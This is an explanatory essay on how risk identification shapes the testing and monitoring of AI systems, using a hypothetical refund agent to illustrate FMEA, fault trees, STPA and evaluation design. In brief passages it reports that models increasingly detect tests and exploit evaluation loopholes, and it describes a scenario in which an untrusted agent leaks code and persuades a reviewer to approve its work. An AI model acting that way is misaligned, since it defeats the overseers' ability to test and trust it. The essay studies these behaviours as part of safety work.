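# How risk identification determines the testing and monitoring of AI systems

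## What risk identification is, and how later safety work depends on it

Risk identification means finding and describing what could go wrong with a system, before anyone estimates how likely or severe the harm would be. Engineers have long done it for missiles, aircraft and medical devices, and AI companies now do it for their models. It comes early in safety work, and much of what follows depends on it, including which tests engineers write, how thorough they make them, what the people running the system watch for, and whether the project may go ahead.

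Suppose a shop builds a customer-service AI, the "refund agent", that reads order records and can issue refunds. Shortly before launch, a manager asks a team to "test whether it is safe". The team cannot write a test from that instruction because it doesn't specify what to try or what result would count as bad. The manager may fear that customers will talk the agent into refunding goods they never sent back, or that it will reveal one customer's address to another. Each risk needs its own test, with its own fake accounts and pass mark. The team could just chat with the agent and see what happens, but someone would still have to recognise a bad answer.

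The word "safe" is part of the problem because it is commonly misunderstood. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers usually call Guide 51, is advice from two international standards bodies to people who draft safety standards. It explains that "safe" means protected from recognised hazards that are likely to cause harm, although the public takes it to mean protected from all hazards. It therefore recommends replacing the word with the objective where possible, as in "protective helmet" for "safety helmet". The manager's request, rewritten that way, might read "find out whether a customer can get a refund without returning anything". A team can test that, but only after someone has recognised such refunds as a hazard.

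### The terms

A hazard is a condition or property that can lead to harm. The refund agent's power to move money and its access to order records are both hazards, even when nothing goes wrong. A risk is a possible harm, described by how likely and how severe it is. ISO/IEC break likelihood down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of an event that can cause harm, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the damage. For the refund agent, these would be how many customers can reach it, how often one of them tricks it into paying, and whether the shop can get the money back.

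Risk identification produces a list of risks, which the risk register records along with the assumptions behind it and the measures against each risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a survey of gaps in current practice, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say the register should also record the scope of the team's work, its methods and the changes between versions, so that others can trace and audit the work. If a risk is missing, a later reader would want to know whether the team ruled it out or never looked for it.

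Risk analysis examines how an identified risk would come about, how likely it is and how severe it would be. It can produce a risk scenario, which is a step-by-step account of how a hazard leads to a particular harm. For example, a customer falsely tells an AI agent that a parcel arrived empty. The agent can't check, and its instructions favour the customer, so it pays a refund. The customer then posts the trick on a forum, and four hundred people copy it. A risk model, which companies often call a threat model, is a set of such scenarios with the causal links and, where possible, the probabilities spelled out. ISO/IEC treat hazard identification as part of risk analysis, while other standards separate the two, and Ziosi and colleagues note that many techniques do both at once. Under either definition, estimating the likelihood of a harm depends on first identifying it.

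The next step is to look for problems in the system itself, through evaluations, red-teaming and monitoring. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, a tester might give an agent 500 scripted refund requests, 100 of them fraudulent, and count how many of the fraudulent ones it pays. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail. It is directed if the attackers pursue listed risks and open-ended otherwise. Monitoring means watching a system in use, inside or outside the company, for signs of harm, such as one account collecting six refunds in a week.

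"Evaluation" has a second meaning that causes confusion. In ISO's *Risk management* (2018), a general standard better known as ISO 31000, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of the analysis with criteria set beforehand, to decide where more action is needed. "Judging acceptability" is a clearer name for this step, which people do in a meeting without running a model. Ziosi and colleagues place model evaluations a stage earlier, inside risk analysis, and caution that these tests show what a model can do but do not directly measure the risk it poses. Suppose the refund agent pays 4 of the 100 fraudulent requests. The same score would mean a nuisance for a shop with a $50 cap and a clerk who reviews every payment, but could mean ruin if the shop had neither.

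A gate is a point that work may not pass until a stated condition is met. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that, once reached, triggers stated safeguards or a halt. Both appear in safety frameworks, the published policies in which AI companies say which severe risks they assess and what they do about them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Aviation sets limits on risk directly. Ziosi and colleagues report that, in US practice, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A capability threshold is a proxy for a limit on risk, so someone has to supply an argument linking the ability to the harm.

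### The order of work and its origin

In the usual order, set out by ISO, an organisation first fixes the scope of the exercise and its criteria, including how much risk it is willing to take. It then identifies risks, analyses them, judges whether they are acceptable and treats those that are not. The version in Guide 51 is closer to product engineering. It starts from the likely users, including vulnerable ones, the intended use, and the misuse that a supplier can reasonably foresee. The next steps are to identify the hazards at each stage of the product's life, estimate and judge each risk, and reduce it until it is tolerable. Design changes are the first choice for reducing risk, followed by guards, and then instructions to users. For the refund agent, that means removing the power to make large payments before adding a fraud filter, and adding the filter before writing a warning in the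 staff manual. Neither scheme has a separate stage for testing. Tests either feed the analysis or check afterwards whether the measures worked.

This order comes from system safety engineering, which grew out of American missile programmes. Aircraft designers had long used an approach that *The History of System Safety* calls "fly-fix-fly", in which they built an aircraft, flew it until a problem appeared or it crashed, corrected the fault and flew again. Missile programmes changed this practice. In the 1950s each engineer was responsible for the reliability of his own component, but nobody was responsible for the safety of the whole system, as Leveson recounts in *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013). Within eighteen months of the Atlas F fleet of 71 missiles becoming operational, four blew up in their silos during testing, and investigators traced many of the early losses to design,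 operations and management. The later Minuteman missile was the first weapon with a formal safety programme written into its contract. NASA built its own programme after the Apollo 1 fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In July 1969 the US military issued a general standard, which the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1977) later replaced. One reason to start early is cost. Leveson estimates that 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety are made in the concept, requirements and architecture stages, when removing a hazard is still cheap.

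### Content, rigour and permission

Later work depends on risk identification in three separate ways, and a project can respect one while ignoring the others.

Most obviously, the list of identified risks determines what engineers test. Where a standard sets performance requirements, ISO/IEC ask for a list of the risks to be controlled, a clear requirement for each control measure and a detailed method for verifying it. Their example is a maximum stopping distance for a mobile machine travelling at 20 km/h. That brake test exists because someone recognised that the machine might fail to stop in time. In AI, according to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A general biology exam would not measure this, so someone first had to identify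 the harm, the kind of person who might cause it and the sort of help that would matter.

A list of risks can also steer tests away from the danger. When NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, every component had worked as specified. The problem was in the interaction between the sensors in the landing legs and the software that shut down the descent engines, so testing each part against its specification would not have revealed it. Leveson argues that if the engineers had known about this scenario, they would have changed the software so that it did not issue the shutdown command in that case. Similarly, Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' AI safety frameworks concentrate on what models can do and how they tend to behave, and cover less systematically the setting in which a model runs and the tools it can reach. A risk register with the same emphasis would lead to a test of how easily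 customers can fool the refund agent, but it might omit the case where a payment system times out, prompts the agent to try again and pays twice.

Second, the assessed severity of a possible accident decides how thoroughly engineers test. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the current descendant of the 1969 standard, sorts possible accidents into four severity categories. The lowest covers losses under $100,000, and the highest covers deaths or losses of $10 million or more. Engineers combine the category with a probability level to get a rating of high, serious, medium or low. An accident in the top category never rates below medium, however improbable, unless the designers have eliminated the hazard. Software functions whose failure could cause an accident in the top two categories are "safety-critical", and those in the lower two are "safety-related". The standard uses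 "level of rigor" to mean the depth and breadth of analysis and verification needed for enough confidence in a safety-critical or safety-related function.

That scale can also be applied to the refund agent, although it wasn't designed for this use. A thousand wrongful refunds capped at $50 each would total at most $50,000, which falls in the lowest category, so a few hundred scripted conversations may be enough testing. If the shop removed the cap and connected the agent to its main account, the loss could pass $1 million. The same function would then be safety-critical, and a few hundred conversations would seem too few.

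The Department of Defense generally prefers to estimate a hazard's likelihood from figures on how often it occurs, and accepts verbal descriptions where no figures exist. Leveson argues that subjective judgements of likelihood are usually adequate early in a design, when nothing better is available, and that a calculation that leaves out design errors and bad management can breed complacency. That seems right for new AI systems, which have little history to count. But a team that wrongly ranks a harm as minor will test for it lightly, find little and take the result as support for the ranking. For the same reason, a record of few or no accidents is weak evidence of safety, and ISO/IEC caution that it need not mean a low risk.

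Risk assessment can also be a condition for work to proceed. The Department of Defense requires the appropriate authority to accept the risks before a project exposes people, equipment or the environment to known hazards. For risks rated serious or high, a representative of the users must formally agree first. The rule covers tests as well as final use, so one system may need several acceptances over its life. A rule of this kind would cover a trial of the refund agent with real customers and money. Some governments have begun to write similar duties into law for AI, and the EU has a detailed text in the Safety and Security chapter of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 ("the Code").

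The requirement for permission is weak because it covers only "known" risks. An authority can accept or refuse only the risks it is shown, so an empty register would pass approval. Filling in the register doesn't ensure that the listed risks are tested, either. The refund team could complete it, collect the signature and then run whatever public benchmark was available. The team would have met the requirement without learning anything about the risks it listed.

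### Why the order is a loop

Tests depend on the risk register, but they can also reveal risks missing from it. For example, a team reading transcripts from its fraud evaluation might notice that the agent, trying to be helpful, read a stranger's address aloud to confirm a delivery. The team would then add this unlisted risk to the register and test for it in the next round.

ISO says that the risk management process is often presented as a sequence but is iterative in practice, and the Department of Defense also expects some going back and forth between its steps. After a system enters service, accident reports and user feedback may reveal new hazards or show that a known risk is larger or smaller than previously thought. The responsible authority must then accept the revised risk.

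A programme that tested a system first and listed its risks from the results would miss any risk the tests didn't reveal. This is the fly-fix-fly approach, which worked best with low, slow aircraft. It failed for nuclear weapons and space travel, where the first accident could do too much harm. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, add a difficulty that aircraft never had. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could escape notice before release.

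Requiring a complete list of risks before any test is no better. General-purpose models are new and people use them in ways their makers did not plan, so some risks will occur to nobody until someone has spent time with the model. A team can reasonably do only part of the work before testing, and that part changes with each pass through the loop. Before its first trial, the refund team needs to recognize that the agent moves money, roughly estimate the worst loss, and decide whether to use real accounts. That may be enough to begin a trial with fake accounts. Before a trial with real accounts, the team needs the findings from the fake ones, an estimate of what a mistake would cost, and someone with the authority to accept that cost.

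## Methods for finding risks before testing

A team can list risks by meeting and naming whatever worries it. AI companies seemed to work roughly like this in 2025. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic method for finding hazards. People in a workshop tend to name risks they have already heard of. For the refund agent, they would soon think of dishonest customers, but they might never think of the courier, whose tracking data the agent uses to check that a parcel has come back.

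Teams in older industries use established procedures to examine a whole system piece by piece. The most relevant here are HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and STPA. Each starts from a different point, which affects the risks a team identifies.

### HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from a design specification. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes a team of five or six analysts with a leader, who look for ways the system could deviate from its specification and then work out the causes and consequences. To prompt ideas, they apply a short set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than", to each quantity or flow in the design.

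For the refund amount, the guide word "no" means that a customer who is owed money gets nothing. "More" means that the agent pays $500 on a $50 order, perhaps because it misplaced a decimal point. "Reverse" means that the customer's card is charged instead of credited, which few people would think of unprompted. The team lists these deviations in a table with their causes and consequences. To identify deviations, the team needs a specification of the correct behavior. The shop has one for payments (refund the price paid, to the card used), but it has nothing so exact for "be helpful to customers".

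In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst divides a system into components, lists each one's purpose and the ways it could fail, and records the cause of each failure and its effect on the whole system. The analyst then scores each failure. Sulaman and colleagues rate severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiply the three to get a "risk priority number" from 1 to 125. They tried this on a car system that warns of a collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. A failure to switch from automatic to manual braking scored 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. An attacker posing as one of the car's sensors was rated just as severe, but scored only 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

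Sulaman and colleagues admit that the number is sometimes misleading. Deliberate attacks are one example. A probability of 1 on their scale means 0.01 percent, which makes sense for a part that occasionally fails, but someone who profits from a failure may cause it every day. A shop that divided its testing time according to these scores would spend very little of it on fraud.

Fault tree analysis starts from a harm and works back to its causes. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) traces the method to Bell Laboratories, which developed it in the early 1960s to analyse the Minuteman missile. The analyst needs a known harm and a description of the design. The analyst puts the harm at the top of the tree and the events that could cause it below, joined by AND or OR, then keeps splitting events until they are too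 basic to split further. The last step is to find the smallest combinations of these basic events that are enough to cause the harm, called "minimal cut sets".

Suppose the refund agent may pay up to $50 on its own and a clerk must approve anything larger. The harm at the top is a refund for goods that never came back, and a small tree for it would read:

(false claim OR wrong order record) AND (amount of $50 or less OR careless approval)

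That gives four minimal cut sets, each combining a cause from the left with one from the right. A more careful clerk would prevent two of the four combinations but would do nothing about the small payments. If the engineers know how likely each event is, and the events are independent, they can multiply the probabilities in each pair. But a fault tree doesn't identify the harm at the top, so someone must have thought of it already.

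### STPA

Leveson began developing system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) in 2004. It is based on the premise that accidents come from inadequate control, whether or not a part breaks. This makes it suitable for accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every component worked as specified.

The analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders will not accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. "Hazard" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary safety work: a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around the system are bad enough. Sulaman and colleagues explain that hazards should exclude states the system must be in to do its job. In STPA, the refund agent's power to move money is therefore not a hazard, but "the system pays a refund that nobody is owed" is one. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint,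 in this case that the system must not pay a refund that nobody is owed.

The next step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of the control actions each controller sends to the process it controls and the feedback it receives. A controller may be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. Each controller has a "process model", which is its representation of the current situation.

The analysts then take every control action and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

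- The controller does not take the action when safety requires it.
- The controller takes the action when it causes harm.
- The action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The action goes on too long or stops too soon.

The analysts wait until the last step to ask why the controller would behave this way and whether a safeguard already exists. In that step, they write causal scenarios, or "loss scenarios", for each unsafe control action. The causes may include a wrong process model, missing feedback, a software bug or two managers with conflicting goals.

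### The refund agent's risks

The shop wants to avoid three losses: paying money it does not owe, withholding money it owes, and letting one customer's details reach another customer.

The managers are at the top of the control structure. They set the refund policy and the $50 limit, which reach the agent as written instructions, and they receive a weekly total of refunds and any complaints. The agent is below them and can issue a refund, refuse one, pass the case to the clerk or send the customer a message. The clerk can approve or reject the larger refunds, but sees only the agent's summary of the case. The payment system, at the bottom, moves the money and returns a confirmation. The agent never sees the goods, so it has only the customer's word and the order record. The warehouse scanner, the courier's tracking feed and any employee with a login can change that record.

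For the action "issue refund", the customer loses money if the agent does not issue it after the goods have been returned, and the shop loses money if the agent issues it when the goods never came back. A refund can also come too early, before anyone has opened the returned box, or too late, after the customer's bank has taken the money back from the shop, which then pays twice. Duration fits less well because a refund is over in an instant, and analysts may leave a type blank where it makes no sense, as Mylius does for a command that clears an AI agent's memory. Duration still applies here, though, because the agent may keep sending the instruction after a time-out, or stop after the first of three instalments.

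The obvious cause of a refund for unreturned goods is a customer who lies. To find less obvious causes, the analysts check each arrow in the diagram and ask what could give the agent false information. At the arrow from the order record, they would find that the record could be forged. A dishonest employee, or someone who has broken into the courier's system, could mark a $45 bag as returned. The agent would read the record, apply the policy and request the refund, and the payment system would issue it. The shop would lose $45 even though everything it built worked as designed, because nobody compares the record with what is on the warehouse shelf.

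The analysts find the privacy loss only when they move from "issue refund" to "send a message" and go through the same steps again. Repeating the steps for every action is one reason STPA takes time. After the analysts have covered both actions, the risk register might hold six entries.

| Risk | Unsafe control action | Causal scenario | Has a part broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund on a forged order record | Refund issued when not owed | Someone marks unreturned goods as returned, and the agent trusts the record | No |
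| Refund on a false claim | Refund issued when not owed | A customer says the parcel arrived empty, and the agent cannot check | No |
| Refund before inspection | Refund issued too early | The agent pays when the courier scans the label, and the box turns out to hold a brick | No |
| Double payment | Refund instruction goes on too long | The payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, so the agent tries again | Yes, the confirmation link |
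| Owed refund withheld | Refund not issued when owed | The warehouse scanner misses a returned parcel | Yes, the scanner |
| Address disclosed to a stranger | Message sent when it does harm | The agent reads out an address to confirm a delivery without checking who is asking | No |

An FMEA of the same agent would start with the scanner, the order database, the model and the payment link. It would quickly identify the double payment and the withheld refund. An imaginative analyst might also find the forged record by counting "holds false information" as a way for a database to fail. Sulaman and colleagues similarly listed the attacker posing as a measuring device as a failure mode. But the database has stored exactly what somebody typed, so an analyst searching for broken parts has little reason to consider the forged record. A shop with only the FMEA list would probably test time-outs and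 scanners thoroughly and never try a forged return.

### What the comparisons found

The evidence that STPA finds more risks in practice is weaker than its supporters suggest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had 21 students, in three groups of seven, analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used FMEA, fault trees and STPA once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training in the method. The experimenters then calculated what share of the software safety requirements from all three methods each one had produced.

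| Method | Mean share of requirements | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.326 | 0.60 | 94 |
| Fault trees | 0.231 | 0.30 | 88 |

The differences in requirements found and in time taken were statistically significant. The students rated the methods about equally easy to use and understand.

The first column, which Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call "recall", seems to show each method's share of the three methods' combined total, since the figures add up to exactly 1. It can't show the share of real problems that each method caught, as the name suggests, because nobody knew how many requirements there were to find. STPA produced about 36 percent more requirements than FMEA but took about 23 percent more time, so it produced roughly a tenth more per minute. Its lead over fault trees is larger, though a fault tree starts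 from a single harm and might be expected to yield a narrower list.

Sulaman and colleagues got a different result. One of them had already applied STPA to the collision-avoidance system for cars. A second, who had experience with safety-critical systems and had not seen the earlier results, applied FMEA to the same system using the same documents. The two lists were similar, and by a rough estimate the two analyses took about the same time. Sulaman and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA came from people who had created STPA or helped to develop it. In one of these comparisons, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over oceans, the analysts reported 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

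A skilled analyst can evidently find many risks with FMEA, but a comparison with one analyst per method can't separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The student experiment had more participants, but they were beginners. Together, the studies give a modest reason to prefer STPA where software and people interact, but they don't suggest that any single method finds every risk. A team with enough time could use two methods. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Zio, 2022) discusses such combinations for automatic emergency brakes.

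### Fitting the methods to AI

All of these methods are hard to apply to a language model. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, argue that a neural network cannot be divided in this way, and that further training can change how it makes decisions. In an FMEA, the refund agent's model might get a single unhelpful row, "gives a wrong answer". In a fault tree, it would be a basic event with an unknown probability.

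One method is to analyse the system around a model without examining the model's internals. Mylius applied this to a published scenario in which an AI agent of unknown trustworthiness helps with research inside an AI company and might leak confidential code. The analysis lists six possible losses to the company, draws on 18 hazards, and traces one hazard through four unsafe control actions. The causes it identifies include staff who delay a shutdown because a project is urgent, a memory-clearing command that fails unnoticed, and a human reviewer whom the agent persuades to approve its work. Testing the model alone would not reveal the staff delays or the faulty command.

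This was an exercise on paper. The published scenario was a sketch that its creators did not mean to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it proves little, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same ones. The obvious next step is a trial inside a company. Mylius proposes that one or two people run STPA on a single threat model and compare the results with the company's existing list. Google has done something similar for the reliability of its ordinary services. According to Mylius, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects there, and could probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had known about those defects at the start.

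In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three real AI projects: a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian system that learns how much insulin to give a diabetic patient, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew three control diagrams for each project and found that the steps of STPA carried over but the details needed changing. Losses had to include harm to things such as privacy and creativity, as well as injury. A component's place in the diagram could also change. The sepsis model advises the doctor, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on its alarms, the model in effect controls them.

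An audit of the sepsis model might find it acceptably accurate but miss the risk that a doctor who misreads an alarm, or trusts it too much, could still misdiagnose a baby. Rismani and colleagues also found that retraining or wider use can change what a system does after engineers have designed the safeguards, a source of harm that seldom arises in older machines. Similarly, the refund agent may become easier to persuade if its supplier replaces the model, even though the shop's diagram stays the same.

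None of the three cases involved an AI agent. One researcher carried out all the analyses, and colleagues and subject experts checked them. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the analyst's values and assumptions, and suggest that several different people do the analysis and compare their lists. It is also unclear how widely such methods are used. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites an earlier survey of machine-learning researchers, *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), which it says found that FMEA and STPA could help in principle but left it uncertain whether anyone used them in practice.

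Wisakanto and colleagues offer another method for working with a closed model. They start from probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate how likely a chain of events is to damage a reactor core. Since nobody can list every way an AI system might cause harm, they examine a sample. The analyst lists the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (the tools, access and surroundings that let it act) and the parts of society it could affect. The analyst then raises each in turn to its highest plausible level, holding everything else fixed, and looks for harms that become possible. Raising the refund agent's access, for example, might mean letting it read every order and pay any amount.

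Wisakanto and colleagues also separate harm through incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from harm through competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. For example, a refund agent might misread a price, or it might be very good at talking customers into store credit when the shop owes them cash. A test of the agent's accuracy would not catch the second problem. They expect competence to cause the larger harms. The method estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because there is little history from which to calculate anything finer. A workbook then turns the estimates into a report card. The method deliberately gives up depth for breadth, so it can help decide which systems need closer study, but it would be a poor substitute for following one payment through the refund system.

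### Published lists of AI risks

A team can also begin with risks that others have found. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gathers existing lists of risks into a public database at MIT. By March 2026, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domains include privacy and security, misinformation, and misuse. The database also records whether a human or an AI causes each risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after release.

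The average framework covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the range is from 1 to 20. A team that adopts a single published list can therefore expect it to leave out about two-thirds of the subdomains, though some of those may not matter for its system. Only 7 percent of the frameworks include risks from several AI systems interacting. That subdomain would be worth checking for the refund shop, because its control structure is based on the assumption that customers are people. A customer's AI assistant could submit a claim, be refused, and try again with different wording a thousand times overnight, and none of the six entries in the register covers this.

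However, a taxonomy is a weak substitute for analysis. Slattery and colleagues do not record how likely or severe the risks are or how they interact, and they left out lists covering a single industry. One word can also cover different problems, as when "privacy" refers to either a model leaking its training data or government surveillance. Such an entry can remind the shop to think about customers' details, but it cannot show when the agent would read out an address. Rismani and colleagues recommend using taxonomies in the first step of STPA, when analysts choose which losses to consider, and that seems the right place for them.

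### Models with no fixed use

A more basic objection is that HAZOP needs a specification, FMEA parts, and STPA a boundary around the system, while a general-purpose model has none of these in a useful form. People use the same model to write sonnets, answer medical questions and run shops, and its developer cannot draw a control structure for each use.

One response is to analyse a particular deployment. Rismani and colleagues faced the problem with image generators, where "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary to show whether anyone could control a given hazard. They instead drew the boundary around making and publishing one kind of output, such as a storyboard. Within it, people could control the prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Similarly, the refund shop needs to analyse only what its customers, tools and records allow the agent to do, even if its model can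 also answer many chemistry questions.

This works for the shop but much less well for the developer, who has thousands of such customers and will never hear of most of their systems. The developer can instead start from a harm, such as a novice building a biological weapon, and work out which abilities a model would need to help cause it. Mylius similarly suggests that a company that already knows which hazards worry it most should concentrate on preventing those before trying to cover everything.

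Both replies narrow the problem by leaving something out. Starting from a deployment misses uses that nobody has described, and starting from harms misses harms that nobody has named. Work that starts from a deployment must also be redone whenever the shop adds a tool or the supplier changes the model. Taxonomies, the sampling method of Wisakanto and colleagues, and testers who explore a model without a list can fill some of the gaps. No list of risks can therefore be called complete, but a developer who accepts this objection still has to decide what to test, and a partial list is a better basis for that than none.

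Finding risks before release matters most for models that anyone can download. A developer that runs its own model can add a filter or withdraw access after learning of a new harm, so its control structure still includes ways to act after release. Once people have copies on their own computers, the developer loses most of those controls and may be able to do little about a risk it missed.

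## From a risk scenario to an evaluation

An entry in a risk register describes a harm, but a test needs inputs, a procedure and a score. To turn the entry into a test, a team writes the risk as a scenario, splits the scenario into steps, picks the step where the AI system makes the most difference and devises a task to represent it. The team then sets a threshold for the score and decides what to do if a system crosses it. Each stage of this process leaves something out, and people who don't keep those omissions in mind can easily misread the final score.

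### From scenario to action

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) covers every stage. It estimates how much more damage worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, would do if AI made them easier to build. Halstead and Righetti both work at GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy.

Their scenario is an attack like WannaCry or NotPetya, two worms that damaged data on computers around the world in 2017. They put the cost at roughly $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya. The scenario excludes spying, attacks that do physical damage, and worms that rewrite their own code after release. They also counted only economic losses, partly because these are easier to analyse than political or social ones.

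The attacker in this scenario must be willing to do great damage, and must find a flaw in widely used software, write an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and add code that destroys data. This breakdown makes it look as if there is only one route, but an attacker stuck at one step may find a way round it.

Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest step is writing what they call an "elite exploit", one that spreads without any action by the victim, gives the attacker high privileges and works on more than ten million systems. The evidence for this is unusually good. In April 2017 a group leaked elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and within two months attackers had used them in both worms. Many people had been willing to launch such a worm before the leak, but few could write the exploit.

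The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, calls a test of the hardest step a "bottleneck assessment". For example, a lack of laboratory skill may be what stops a novice from making a biological weapon, so the assessment would test whether the model can help with that. The test is informative only if the experts chose the right bottleneck. A "threat simulation" doesn't depend on that choice. Some novices attempt a harmless version of a long stretch of the scenario with the model, others attempt it without, and the testers compare their success. These trials take longer and need more people, so developers tend to keep them for models that have already removed the known bottlenecks.

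Next, evaluators replace the step in the scenario with something they can measure. Halstead and Righetti imagine a study in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full-time for three months, to develop elite exploits. Few companies could run that study for every new model. Companies more often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which an AI agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that testers tell the agent exactly what to look for, and that the solution may have been in its training data. Even elaborate practice networks may have no defenders. All three can make a model look more dangerous than it is, while giving the agent poor tools or instructions can make it look safer.

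A threshold then turns a gradual increase in ability into a yes-or-no result. The choice of a quarter of hackers rather than a tenth is arbitrary. Many company thresholds refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help instead of using numbers, so whoever reads the results must decide whether the threshold has been met. Basing the threshold on harm doesn't remove the difficulty. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that it is unclear how large an AI-driven increase in cybercrime should trigger safeguards, and whether 10 percent would be enough.

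Finally, the company has to act when a model crosses the threshold. Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters about keeping the model on the company's own servers behind safeguards, and about giving trusted defenders four months with it before letting anyone download it. The typical respondent expected either policy to reduce the risk compared with immediate unrestricted release, but respondents disagreed widely about how much. A company could therefore have a good test and a clear threshold and still choose a response that reduces the risk too little.

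### A test for forged returns

The refund agent's risk register includes refunds on forged order records, a risk identified through STPA. The same chain of conversions might apply to this risk as follows.

| Stage | The forged-record test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A customer keeps a $45 bag, gets its record marked "returned" and collects a refund | Forgery for other purposes, such as store credit |
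| Steps | Get access to the record, change it, ask for a refund, receive the money | Other routes, such as bribing the clerk |
| Chosen step | The agent decides whether to pay | How easily an outsider can change a record |
| Task | The agent handles requests whose records the team has forged | Forgeries the team didn't think of |
| Threshold | The agent pays no more than 5 percent of forged requests | How the losses vary in size |
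| Action | Above 5 percent, the clerk must approve every refund | Whether the clerk would notice a forgery |

The obvious first version of this test would be almost useless. The team would copy the order database, mark 60 unreturned items as returned and request refunds for them. The agent would pay all 60 because the forged records look exactly like true ones, and a more intelligent model would do the same.

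This result at least shows that the shop needs a design change. It could give the agent a second source of information, such as the warehouse's own count of goods received, kept where couriers and shop staff can't edit it. The test can then measure whether the agent checks the count and holds the refund when the two sources disagree.

The team should forge records through each route a real forger could use: the courier's tracking feed, an employee's login and the warehouse scanner. It should also include genuine returns, since an agent that refused everybody would otherwise pass. It should count a failure whenever the agent sends a payment instruction for a forged return, even if the agent tells the customer that it has flagged the case for review.

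The 5 percent comes from the amount the shop is prepared to lose. Suppose the managers expect 2,000 forged requests a year at $45 each. If all of them succeeded, the shop would lose $90,000. It will accept a loss of $4,500, which is 5 percent of that. The test can estimate the share of forgeries that succeed, but the figure of 2,000 requests is a guess. It is probably a poor one, because more people will try the trick if it works.

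The action in the last row, sending every refund to a clerk for approval, also has a flaw. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary will probably miss any forgery the agent missed, so this step would mostly add delay unless the shop also shows the clerk the warehouse count.

### What a run without failures can show

Suppose the agent pays none of the forged requests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because a short test can miss a rare failure. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper bound, at 95 percent confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

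(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Sixty trials without a failure put the bound at about 5 percent, so the team needs at least 60 trials of each kind of forgery, or 180 in all. One failure among the 60 would raise the bound for that kind to nearly 8 percent, and the team would have to fix the problem or run more trials.

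The three kinds need separate bounds because forgers choose their method. If the agent rejected every forgery that came through the scanner or the courier but paid half of those made with an employee's login, an average over all three would be misleading, because forgers would soon use only employee logins.

A manager might prefer a bigger and simpler test, such as 3,000 ordinary scripted customer conversations. If these are independent and the agent makes no wrongful refund in any of them, the upper bound on the rate of wrongful refunds is about 3/3,000, or 0.1 percent. If the agent handles a million conversations a year, it could still make about 1,000 wrongful refunds. At $45 each, they would cost $45,000, ten times what the shop was prepared to lose on forgeries.

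The larger problem is that the bound covers only the kinds of input in the test. If none of the 3,000 conversations involved a forged record, the result gives no information about this risk, and an agent that paid out on every forged record would have the same perfect score. If 30 of them involved one, the bound for forgeries would be about 10 percent, because only those 30 conversations test how the agent handles forgeries.

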